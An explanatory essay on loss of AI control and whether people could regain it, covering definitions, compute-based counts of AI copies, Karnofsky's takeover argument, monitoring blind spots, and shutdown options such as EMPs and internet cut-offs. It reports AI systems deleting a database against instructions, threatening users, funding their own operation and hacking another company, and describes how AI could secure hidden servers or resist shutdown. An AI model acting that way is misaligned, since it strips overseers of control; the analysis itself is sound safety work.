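# Whether humans could regain control from AI systems that outnumber them

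## What it means to lose control and to regain it

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, loss of control is a state in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control. Researchers and governments have mostly asked how likely this is and how to prevent it. Fewer have asked whether people could regain control. That depends on how many systems they would face, how far daily life relies on those systems, who can switch them off, and whether the law allows it. It may also depend on choices legislatures make long before control is lost, such as whether to give AI systems legal rights.

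People worried about losing control to machines before computers existed. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed a letter titled "Darwin among the Machines" by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer and later a novelist. Butler applied Darwin's new theory of evolution to machinery. He wrote that machines were improving faster than any animal or plant, that more and more people spent their lives tending them, and that machines would eventually hold supremacy over the world. He proposed, with some irony, that people destroy every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he argued, the objection proved that people had already lost control and accepted the loss.

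The argument moves too quickly from being unable to live without a thing to being unable to direct it. People in 1863 could not have given up pumps, looms or wheat without mass hardship, but mill owners still started, adjusted and stopped their looms every working day. The narrower claim that dependence can take away the option of stopping a machine still holds, and an observer may see nothing change when that happens.

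### Models, copies, agents and control

An AI *model* is a computer program that turns inputs, such as a question, into outputs, such as an answer. Developers train it on large amounts of data rather than writing its behaviour by hand. Training adjusts a vast set of numbers, the *weights*, which largely determine how the model responds. The weights can be stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing hardware can run many instances of the model at once. Each running instance is a *copy*, and stopping one leaves the others running. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, points out that developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights.

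An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, such as running code, sending messages or handing tasks to other agents, with little human input. A chatbot that only answers questions leaves any action to a person, but an agent's errors can take effect before anyone has looked at them.

*Control* over AI systems is the practical ability of people, through their institutions, to set the systems' goals, see what they do, correct them and stop them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticises much of the literature for discussing loss of control without first explaining what control is. It defines control more broadly, as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this account, a person or group in control can choose and change goals, has a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and has enough capacity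 to cope with whatever disturbs its plans (called "requisite variety" in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback). The parts of the organisation must also pursue goals that fit the overall one. Control weakens if any of these conditions fails.

Their definition concerns control over what people want from the world, such as a reliable food supply, and only indirectly control over AI systems. Two of their observations also apply to the narrower sense of control. The first is that control has levels, so a ministry may lose track of how its software ranks applications but still decide what the programme is for. The second is that control depends on whose control is meant, since a company's directors may control a system while the public has no say over it. By most definitions this isn't a loss of control, because someone is in charge, but for most people it could be little different in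 practice. Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone is enough.

### What the definitions require

Definitions of loss of control differ most on whether the loss has to be hard to reverse. The wording varies even within the international report. In the chapter on the subject, Bengio and colleagues describe scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". Their executive summary and glossary instead use the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". If a government knew exactly which data centres it had to close, but closing them would ruin the country, it would have a clear path to regaining control. Its situation would count as loss of control under the chapter's wording, but arguably not under the glossary's.

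Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, also require that there be no clear path back. Their definition is broader, though, because it includes people passively ceding control as well as systems actively undermining it. They accept that control could be lost through slow changes across the economy, culture and government. The international report's chapter covers only active loss of control and treats over-reliance on AI separately.

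The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, does not require a loss of control to be lasting. It is concerned with "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025). *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as developers no longer being able to reliably predict or steer what a system does, which could also be temporary.

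These definitions can classify the same incident differently. In one real case, a coding system deleted a company's entire production database despite instructions to change nothing. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions this as one of several cases in which users could not reliably direct a system. Such cases arguably count as loss of control under the Code, but not under a definition that requires there to be no clear path back, because the users easily regained control.

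Under the stricter definitions of loss of control, asking whether control can be regained comes close to a contradiction. If loss of control means that regaining it is impossible, then any successful recovery shows that control was never lost. "No clear path" is a little looser, since people sometimes find a path that was not clear beforehand, and "extremely costly" deliberately allows for recovery. From here on, loss of control means only that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control. How hard that is to reverse is a separate question to be answered case by case.

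Whether loss of control has already happened also depends on the definition. Under the Code's wording it plausibly has, in small ways. Under the stricter wordings, Bengio and colleagues concluded from evidence published before December 2025 that AI systems lacked the necessary capabilities. Casper and Mindermann repeated that judgement in July 2026, but reported that some agents could already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 empirical studies of properties such as deception and self-replication and rated loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence rather than a probability. The studies covered systems released up to mid-2025, which they place a generation behind the frontier. All three assessments lag behind the systems now in use, and none tested whether people could regain control.

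### Degrees of loss

Because the definitions cover such different events, Stix and colleagues propose sorting scenarios by degree on two axes. *Severity* is how many people an event affects and how badly. *Persistence* is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which includes both stopping the system from doing more damage and halting the damage already under way.

To fill the chart they reviewed 130 works, found 40 scenarios that met at least one official definition of loss of control, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough to price. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. The others include engineered pandemics, failures of critical infrastructure and a large war. Economic cost stands in for both axes, on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 100:

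score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

A loss of $1.4 billion scores about 62 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The $1.4 billion is the inflation-adjusted value of a $1 billion threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies set in 2011 for a cyberattack on data of national importance.

The chart yields three degrees:

- **Deviation** covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience, stay below the $1.4 billion threshold and are relatively easy to contain. The wiped database belongs here.
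- **Bounded loss of control** covers events that do great damage and are difficult to contain, though people can still manage it, perhaps at great cost.
- **Strict loss of control** covers events of maximal severity that are permanent.

The scheme helps to separate an embarrassing malfunction from a national emergency. It is less helpful on recovery, partly because of its method. The scenarios contained too little detail to estimate persistence separately, so each one received the same dollar figure on both axes. The paper defends this as roughly right for the cases it plots. But it forces every point onto the diagonal, so the chart cannot show the Bounded degree as Uuk and colleagues summarise it, with high severity and low persistence.

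Persistence also doesn't cover restoring what was lost. Stix and colleagues compare it to stopping a row of dominoes mid-fall without standing the fallen ones back up. A country could score well on this measure by switching off a dangerous system, even if nobody was left who could do the system's work.

The scheme's largest omission, in its Strict category, is human disempowerment, which the paper leaves out of scope because it is too uncertain for its method. The summary equates Strict with human extinction, although the chapter itself gives extinction as an example and draws the upper boundary at the point where humanity loses control over its future absolutely. In practice, then, the only permanent loss the scheme describes is one that nobody survives. A future in which people live comfortably but have no say over the systems that run their country would have no price and would not appear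 on the chart. The exclusion is reasonable for a study that aimed at measurable thresholds, but it removes the central case for the question of regaining control, in which people survive and can try to regain it.

### Losing control and surviving it

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes permanent human disempowerment from extinction and from an irreversible collapse of civilisation. Disempowered humans lose meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation, though they may still be materially prosperous. The paper counts this loss as permanent only if humanity has also permanently lost any realistic means of restoring that influence.

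Handing decisions to AI systems is not enough to show that people have permanently lost control, since they may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. An argument for permanent loss has to show that authority passes to AI systems, that people's influence then gradually declines, and that they finally lose the means of regaining control. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. Plenty of writing about dependence on AI shows that authority passes to AI systems but only assumes that people cannot take it back.

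They also treat prevention and recovery separately. For prevention, they define a gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t), between what AI systems can do at a given time and what people can do to understand, constrain and interrupt them. They concede that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula is shorthand and nobody can compute it. They give recovery its own term, although the same institutions and infrastructure may serve both. A society could therefore be poor at preventing a loss of control and fairly good at reversing one, or the reverse.

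Chin and colleagues summarize three mechanisms of disempowerment, described by the philosopher Adam Bales, through which surviving humans could also lose influence. Under *domination*, AI systems actively exercise power over people. Under *incapacitation*, AI systems undermine people's power to get the things they value, which can happen without AI systems ruling over them. Under *disenfranchisement*, AI systems play the key role in determining humanity's future, whether or not people live comfortably in the meantime.

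Reversing each condition would be a different task. A dominated population faces an opponent that can act against its plans. An incapacitated one may face no opposition but lack the skills, money or machinery. Disenfranchised people might have plenty of all these and still find that their votes and orders change nothing important. Gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, would most naturally lead to this last condition, which is also the hardest to notice.

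### The point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI development, argued in a 2020 essay that the date to watch is the *point of no return*, not the date of an AI takeover. He defined it as the day on which people who work to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it by much, and thought it could come years before any dramatic event. Applied to recovery, the point of no return is the moment after which no realistic human action restores control. Systems might still obey every instruction for a long time after that, because nothing has yet caused them to act against what people want.

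Whether control counts as lost depends heavily on what "realistic" means. Suppose that citizens could lawfully vote to replace the systems that govern them, but no majority ever would. Butler would call control lost. By Sienicki and Sienicki's test, the loss is not yet permanent, because the means of restoring control still exist. Their answer seems better, because opinion can turn within weeks after a scandal or a disaster, whereas a country needs years to retrain a profession or rebuild an industry. But while nobody wants to use the alternatives, nobody pays to maintain them, and people eventually lose the ability to reverse their choice.

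The moment when control is lost is also hard to date, even afterwards, because it may be a budget cut, a retirement or a court ruling that drew no attention at the time.

### Five conditions for regaining control

The following five conditions are an unofficial working standard for what people would need to take back control. They follow from the four parts of control and the obstacles described above.

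1. **People notice the loss.** Someone outside the AI systems has to find out that they no longer follow human direction, and others have to believe it.
2. **They agree to act.** Enough of those whose cooperation matters, such as companies, ministries or foreign governments, have to settle on a response before it is too late to work.
3. **They hold the means.** They can reach the hardware, the running copies and the weights, and they have tools and skills that do not depend on the systems they want to stop.
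4. **They can live through the loss of the systems' services.** Food, money, medicine and power keep flowing well enough, or people can bear the interruption.
5. **They have legal authority, or are willing to act without it.** The law lets them correct or stop the systems, or else they accept the consequences of breaking it.

Failing to meet one requirement can make it harder to meet another. People who could not cope with the interruption are unlikely to agree to one, and a government that doubts its legal powers may put off looking for the problem. Meeting all five requirements does not ensure success either, since an AI system that resists can change the conditions while people are still preparing. Three cases show how the requirements apply.

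**A faulty chatbot.** Bengio and colleagues cite an early version of a leading chatbot that produced messages threatening a user with blackmail and hacking. Suppose the maker of such a chatbot decides to withdraw it. The maker learns of the fault within hours because users complain. It needs nobody else's agreement, since it runs the servers and owns the software, and customers can use a rival service until the repair is ready. Under the EU Code this might well count as a loss of control, and the recovery takes a day. If the maker had already published the weights, however, it could stop its own copies but not those on other people's machines. The third condition would then fail, even if the fault was clear and the company was willing to act.

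**A payment system.** In a hypothetical country, AI agents clear every bank transfer and card payment. The banks have retired the old software and dismissed the staff who understood it. The agents begin to delay certain transactions, and nobody can establish why. The problem takes longer to notice here, because a delayed payment has many innocent explanations. The central bank has the legal power to suspend the system, and technicians can cut the electricity. Neither option is much use, because either would stop wages, pensions and grocery deliveries the same day. The fourth condition fails completely, and this causes the second to fail too, since every bank has reason to argue for waiting another week.

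People could regain control in this case, but with great difficulty. Engineers could build a replacement while the existing system kept running, and people would have to put up with that system's behaviour until the replacement was ready. Whether the country has passed a point of no return depends on whether human engineers can build the replacement. If they can, the banks' decision to retire the old software was only an expensive mistake. If only AI agents of the same kind can write and test the new system, the country would have to trust the systems it was trying to replace. Keeping an old clearing system in working order would have avoided most of this, but it would have meant paying every year for something that looked useless until it was needed.

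**A state administered by AI systems with rights.** The last case is, in Bales's terms, disenfranchisement. AI systems assess taxes, award benefits, issue permits and schedule the police, and they do it well. The legislature has made them legal persons, which can hold rights and duties as companies do. Over the years, ministers have come to approve what the systems propose, and instructions that contradict those proposals have less and less effect.

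In this case, every condition is in doubt. People learn about their government from records that the systems compile, so a loss of influence would be hard to document. Agreement would be even harder to reach. Many citizens would lose good service, and some may object on principle. Bengio and colleagues note that as people form stronger emotional attachments to AI systems, some may seek to remove restrictions on them for ethical reasons. The officials who could run a tax office by hand have left. An interruption would resemble the one in the payment case, but it would affect all of public life.

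The law gave the central bank its power to act, but here it is an obstacle. If a minister orders a shutdown, a court may issue an order protecting the systems. The legislature can repeal the systems' rights, but offices run by the systems would have to carry out the repeal. People could act unlawfully instead, but they would then lose the support of those who wanted change but would not break the constitution to get it. None of this by itself makes the loss of control permanent. Under Sienicki and Sienicki's test, it matters whether a vote in the legislature still changes what the offices do, which a country can find out only by holding such a vote.

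## When AI systems outnumber people

None of the three cases depended on how many AI systems there were, and one payment system was enough to leave a country stuck. The number still affects the chance of recovery, because a large population of AI systems is harder to watch, gets more done while people argue about a response, and might be able to resist that response. But "outnumber" can mean at least four things, and AI systems could outnumber people in one sense long before they do in another.

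The simplest way to count AI systems is to count running copies. This is a poor measure of how much work they do, since one copy may sit idle while another works many times faster than a person. To account for this, one can instead estimate how many people it would take to do the work the systems do in a day.

The number of independent decision-makers could be far lower than the number of AI systems. Ten thousand copies of one model share the same weights and tend to reach the same conclusion when given the same instructions and information, so their agreement is little more evidence than one copy's opinion. Copies with different tasks differ more. *The Adolescence of Technology*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes millions of copies that can each act independently on unrelated tasks, though they would still share whatever dispositions their training produced.

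The number of legal rights holders depends only on the law. A legislature could recognise every running copy, every model or none of them, and the total would change overnight even if the amount of hardware stayed the same.

### How many copies can run at once

The number of copies depends on hardware, and a short formula gives a rough answer:

copies running at once = usable computing power ÷ computing power per copy

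A language model produces text in *tokens*, pieces that average about three-quarters of a word. For each token, the chips perform roughly one multiplication and one addition per *active parameter*, which is a weight that the model uses for that token. Many large models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. This gives:

computing power per copy ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

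Each copy of a model with 49 billion active parameters needs about 4.9 × 10¹² operations a second to write 50 tokens a second. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, but chips seldom get near their peak while serving a model. If they achieve 20% of it, an owner with 200,000 comparable chips would have about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, enough to run about 8 million copies.

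The result changes in proportion to each assumption. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, assumes utilisation of 5–30%. That range alone would put the example between 2 million and 12 million copies. A model ten times as large would cut the number to a tenth. The example also assumes that the owner uses every chip to run the model and none to train the next one.

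Memory is the main reason real services depart from the formula. Eight million copies on 200,000 chips comes to about 40 per chip. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each copy could have at most 2 gigabytes, and the model's weights take up part of that. Each copy also has to store intermediate results for all the text it has handled so far. An agent halfway through a large software project therefore needs much more memory than a chatbot answering a short question.

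Memory speed is also a problem, because a chip has to fetch the weights from memory each time it produces a token, and this can take longer than the arithmetic. Operators get round this by *batching*, or producing the next token for many copies after a single fetch. Larger batches leave less of the chip idle, but each copy runs more slowly, and the stored text of all the copies has to fit in memory at once. Epoch AI notes that memory speed typically limits how fast tokens are written when the text is long. Its later analysis, *Is a compute crunch coming?*, models reading a prompt separately from writing an answer. For agents on long tasks, 8 million is probably too high.

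### How much work the copies do

Epoch AI estimates 7 million digital workers for OpenAI alone. This is close to the figure in the example, but mostly by coincidence, because Epoch AI measures the amount of work done, while the formula gives the number of copies.

Epoch AI estimated how many tokens OpenAI's GPT-5 produced in a day around September 2025, using the company's hardware and, separately, the number of messages users received. Its median estimate was about 19 trillion. It converted these tokens into human working days in two ways. The first used the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which implies that GPT-5 was equivalent to 80 million workers. The second used software tasks timed by the research organisation METR, on which GPT-5 needed 100,000 to 1 million tokens to do what took a person an hour. This implies only 2.4 million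 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods gave 7 million, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

The 8 million copies in the example would write about 35 trillion tokens a day if they ran nonstop. Measured by thinking speed, they would equal nearly 150 million people; measured by the software tasks, they would equal between 4 million and 44 million. The estimate depends on how much human work a token is taken to represent. All these figures cover only tasks that the model can do, and Epoch AI says explicitly that OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

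Estimates of the number of AI workers depend heavily on how a worker is defined. *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026), a calculation on the personal website 01.me, estimates 6.8 million AI workers worldwide, fewer than Epoch AI's median for one company half a year earlier. But it defines a worker as producing 57.6 million tokens a month, about twelve times the number Epoch AI derived from human thinking speed.

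Forecasts for the near future emphasize speed more than the number of copies of an AI system. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million copies, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Together they would use only 6% of the company's computing power.

### Agents already at work

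Hardware estimates show how many AI systems companies could run, but counts of agents in use are scarcer. The most detailed come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that in August 2026 the internal platform that Anthropic's staff used most had about 30,000 agents running at once on research and engineering. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to its stock-market filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. That is nearly six agents on this one platform for each employee.

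In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, company researchers Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) measured hours instead, and found that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by employees. Agent hours had overtaken human hours only in March, and in the research departments the ratio had reached 19 to 1, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. The ratio of agents to employees is also about six to one, but the two figures do not confirm each other because they must cover different sets of agents. If 30,000 agents ran day and night, they would log about 24 hours for every hour of a 40-hour week worked by 5,300 people. Both figures also come from a company that sells such agents and was preparing to sell its shares.

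AI systems can therefore already outnumber an organisation's staff, both in copies and in hours. Outnumbering humanity would take far more computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that the world's AI computing power is equivalent to around 20 million H100s. On the assumptions of the worked example, all of it could run about 800 million copies, or one for every ten people, and only if its owners stopped using it for anything else. With a model a tenth of the size, it could run about 8 billion copies, or roughly one per person. But these systems would be much weaker, and it isn't clear why their greater number should make people fear them more.

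To regain control, people must first notice that they have lost it, and the ratio of agents to staff within a single organisation already affects whether they can. Wilmers and colleagues report that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Anthropic relies on software for most of its monitoring. Mint reports that an automated monitor checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Another system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person. If the monitoring software shared a blind spot with the agents, the people reading those 50 transcripts would have little chance of finding out.

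### Whether numbers give power

The best-known argument from numbers to power is a few years old. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made it in 2022 in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. Earlier writers had mostly imagined a single system far cleverer than any person. Karnofsky argued that AI systems no more capable than people could also defeat humanity, by which he meant kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. His argument has five premises:

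1. A developer builds an AI system that can do more or less any intellectual work a person could do remotely from a computer.
2. The computing power that trained the system can then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year.
3. The copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on each chip, so their number grows into the billions.
4. The copies share an aim that conflicts with humanity's survival or freedom, and they coordinate to achieve it.
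5. People cannot shut down enough of them in time.

The second premise is that whoever finishes training an AI system can run a very large workforce of copies the same day. Karnofsky assumed that the system, which he imagined arriving around 2036, would take 10³⁰ operations to train and 10¹⁴ operations a second to run. The computing power used to train it could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. He noted that these copies would outnumber the US armed forces more than a hundredfold and equal 5–10% of the world's working-age population. These figures could be badly wrong and the premise would still hold, as long as training a model takes vastly more computing power than running it.

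The evidence on growth is mixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the list-price value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September 2026. So AI labour seems to speed up AI development. But one of Anthropic's founders, summarising METR's findings, wrote that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Karnofsky's premise depends on a loop that AI systems could keep going against people's wishes, and people still choose the research, pay for it and own the chips.

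The argument depends mostly on the premise that the AI systems share an aim, which Karnofsky openly assumed, leaving the reasons for later essays. It therefore supports only the claim that a very large population of capable AI systems could win if it turned on people together, and it gives no probability of this happening.

A majority also doesn't rule just because it is larger. Soldiers have usually far outnumbered the kings and generals they obeyed. A soldier who wants to disobey has to find out who else would join him, and asking the wrong person could get him killed. Karnofsky would reply that this obstacle can vanish quickly. He compares AI systems to a population before a revolution, which mostly avoids doomed attacks and then moves fast once people see that they can succeed together. For the same reason, he doubts that early warnings would give people enough time to prevent a takeover.

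Copies of one model might coordinate even more easily. They can exchange messages in moments, and because they share their weights, each can probably predict what the others will do. Agents have already acted against outsiders in a small way. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* mentions that OpenAI's models hacked the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. But copies of one model don't necessarily share an aim. Two copies that work for rival firms receive opposing instructions, and if both follow them, they will compete much as the firms' employees do.

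Karnofsky also considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI systems and will keep one another in check. He answers that this balance doesn't help if the AI systems side with each other against people. That assumption is much stronger for systems that several developers trained separately than for copies of one model. A world that relied on a single model would lose most of the protection that rivalry might offer.

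### Shared weights

Shared weights are also the copies' main weakness, because every copy has the same faults and a trick that stops one will often stop the rest. A developer who still controls all the servers can retrain the model once and replace every copy, which is far easier than changing the minds of 8 million people. But Epoch AI points out that if millions of digital workers learned from their tasks and shared what they learned, they could build up knowledge much faster than people. Depending on who controls the updates, an update could spread a repair to every copy or a skill that made the copies harder to stop.

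Withdrawing every copy of a model at once would bring back the problem of the payment system. An organisation that used several unrelated models could remove the faulty one and keep some of its work going, but it would have more kinds of system to check.

### Where the copies run

Karnofsky concedes that if everyone could see that AI systems were trying to defeat humanity, people could drastically cut the number of these systems by attacking or shutting down the few areas that hold most of the servers. So in his scenario, the AI systems first need a safe place of their own to run. They might persuade or threaten people into renting servers for them, or take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. If they multiply only after securing such a place, people who found it early would face far fewer of them.

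How hard it would be to find depends on who owns the chips. Epoch AI's estimate of world computing power implies that the leading AI companies use less than half, and the rest belongs to owners who may have no part in any agreement to shut down. Governments don't know where all the chips are. A report by Isabel Juniewicz, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises, estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Even 290,000 would be more than enough to run the 8 million copies in the worked example.

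Unlike a human population, a population of AI copies can also recover after people have stopped every copy, as long as one file of the weights survives. To keep the number of copies down, people would have to find the weight files as well as the servers, or control the chips that could run the copies.

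## Switching the systems off

The simplest way to stop uncontrollable AI systems is to turn them off. Every copy runs on chips that need electricity, in a building that somebody owns. But shutting the systems down solves the problem only if four conditions hold. Someone has to know which systems to stop. They, or someone willing to help them, have to be able to reach the hardware. They have to act before the systems finish doing harm or move elsewhere. And stopping the systems has to do less harm than leaving them running.

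For most AI systems in use today, all four premises hold. A shop that finds its customer-service agent insulting people knows which account runs it and can close the account within minutes, though some customers' questions will go unanswered. But any one of the premises can fail while the others hold. If a copy runs on a server that nobody has identified, people can't switch that server off. If it runs in a country whose government won't help, people may know its exact address and still be unable to stop it. Even if the payment system described earlier had been in a well-known building with an obvious power switch, turning it off would have done the country too much harm.

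Companies already sell partial off switches. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the software company MuleSoft that lets an operator halt a single agent or, in an emergency, a whole company account. It blocks the credentials that the agents need but leaves the hardware on. In Stix and colleagues' terms, it removes an agent's *permissions*, the authorisations people have given it. That should be enough to stop an agent that can act only with its operator's passwords, but it would be less effective against one that had obtained other people's.

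### Three last resorts

The argument is weakest against an AI system that has already copied itself around the world. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, asked what the United States could do about such a system alone and at short notice. His findings concern only the worst case, because he assumed that the system posed an imminent and catastrophic threat to people and to the US government. He excluded local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, and any attempt to deter or persuade the system.

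To create an electromagnetic pulse, the United States would detonate nuclear warheads high above the Earth. The pulse from each explosion would induce high voltages in wires on the ground. At its peak, the pulse reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, so even a one-centimetre antenna would pick up 500 volts, which can permanently damage small electronic parts. Longer wires collect more energy, so devices attached to long cables are the most vulnerable.

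Buildings weaken an electromagnetic pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and Vermeer suspects that large computing facilities may be especially well shielded. The pulse might therefore wreck the power grid but leave intact the chips it was meant to destroy. Losing the grid could still cut off electricity to the data centres, along with everyone else. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do under real conditions without setting one off.

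It would also take a great many warheads. One explosion affects more than a million square kilometres, but the field exceeds 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 of them. Vermeer works through an example in which the pulse has to cover a tenth of the Earth's land:

15 million km² ÷ 100,000 km² per explosion = 150 explosions

The explosions could not all happen at once, because the atmosphere needs time to recover between them, and nobody knows how much. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Even if they didn't, the pulse would have crippled the computers and communications people needed to fight whatever was left of the AI system. Vermeer concludes that the pulse may not be viable. If the government can identify particular targets, he thinks cutting off their electricity would probably be better.

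The aim of shutting down the internet would be to stop the AI system from spreading and keep its copies from coordinating. Vermeer considers three ways to do it.

The first method uses routing, the process by which networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach. If the largest networks, known as Tier 1 providers, all withdrew their announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and there is no official list of them.

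Another target is the domain name system, which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of those organisations have their headquarters in the United States, which makes this the more manageable option politically. But many other servers keep copies of the directory, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also avoid the directory, which Vermeer calls "a solution to a human problem", by storing the numerical addresses itself.

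The last way is to disconnect the cables. The world has more than 1,500 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to each other, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. A complete disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and near-unanimous agreement among countries, and some traffic would still get through on satellites and private networks.

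None of the three would remove the AI system from any computer. People would have to do that separately, without the internet to coordinate the work, while the same outage disrupted banks, emergency services and much of the infrastructure cities depend on.

**Sending AI against AI.** Vermeer describes two kinds of specialised program that could be used against a hostile AI system. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and take up processing power so that the hostile system could not use it. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the system and delete it. The vermin might need a built-in kill switch so that people could remove them afterwards, but the hostile system might find the switch and use it first.

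The hunter raises a harder problem because it would have to be capable enough to beat an unrestricted opponent while staying under human control. Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. The hunter's one advantage would be that its makers could give it whole data centres, while the hostile system would have to steal computing power piece by piece.

Vermeer rates specialised AI as more likely to work than the other two measures, although it is also the most speculative. He suggests using the hunting programs first, then an internet shutdown, and the pulse only if everything else fails. This order makes sense because the hunting programs would need the internet to spread. He concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, and that governments should try to prevent a crisis and agree in advance on plans for one.

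This is a preliminary study by one author, and its pessimistic conclusions follow partly from its assumptions. Vermeer repeatedly assumes that the AI system can find new routes or outwit its hunters. A less capable system might fail at these things, and an internet shutdown that only slowed it could be worth the disruption. It is also uncertain whether a system could copy itself so widely, and the self-replication studies that Uuk and colleagues graded cover systems only up to mid-2025.

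### Chips that need a licence

Preparation could make the hardware easier to shut down. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed that advanced AI chips should run only with valid authorisation, which Axios calls an "operating license". Without it, a chip would stop working, and the AI systems running on it would lose its computing power.

The appeal of licensing chips is clearest if the licences expire after a set time. An ordinary off switch works only if someone knows where it is and decides to use it, whereas a chip with an expiring licence stops unless someone decides to renew it. Officials would not have to find a smuggled chip, because it would stop wherever it was once its licence expired. Delay would also help a government that could not agree on what to do, since the chips would get closer to expiry while it argued.

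Chip licences that expire would help only if a person decided whether to renew them. An office that renewed every licence automatically would keep the chips running even after an unnoticed loss of control. The licences would also have to distinguish between users. If the only way to stop a dangerous model was to let every licence in a region lapse, hospitals and power companies would lose their systems too, and officials would be under pressure to renew. Whoever issued the licences would hold great power over every company and country that depended on them, which gives some of those countries a reason to refuse.

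Progress since 2024 seems modest. Versions of the technology exist, but CNAS says they would need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to cutting-edge AI chips would also have to coordinate so that all such chips carried the mechanism. In 2026 Axios still described the licence as a proposal. Meanwhile, companies have kept installing chips. Unless manufacturers can add a licence to chips they have already sold, those chips would keep running without one until they wore out or their owners replaced them.

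### Not knowing who the attacker is

Vermeer's study starts after the government has established that an AI system is behind the attack. A second RAND project covered the days before that. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025. In each two-hour session, participants played the senior members of the National Security Council, who advise the president in a crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

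In the first half, a cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems across the United States. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries reported similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, a week later, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate, and their motives were unknown.

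The participants' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war that called for rapid mobilisation to forestall a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had, the United States would want a broad coalition that included China. If the attacker was an AI system, the two countries would have to cooperate at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading. A government can't easily mobilise against China while asking for its help, so wrongly blaming China could turn the most important partner in a shutdown into an enemy.

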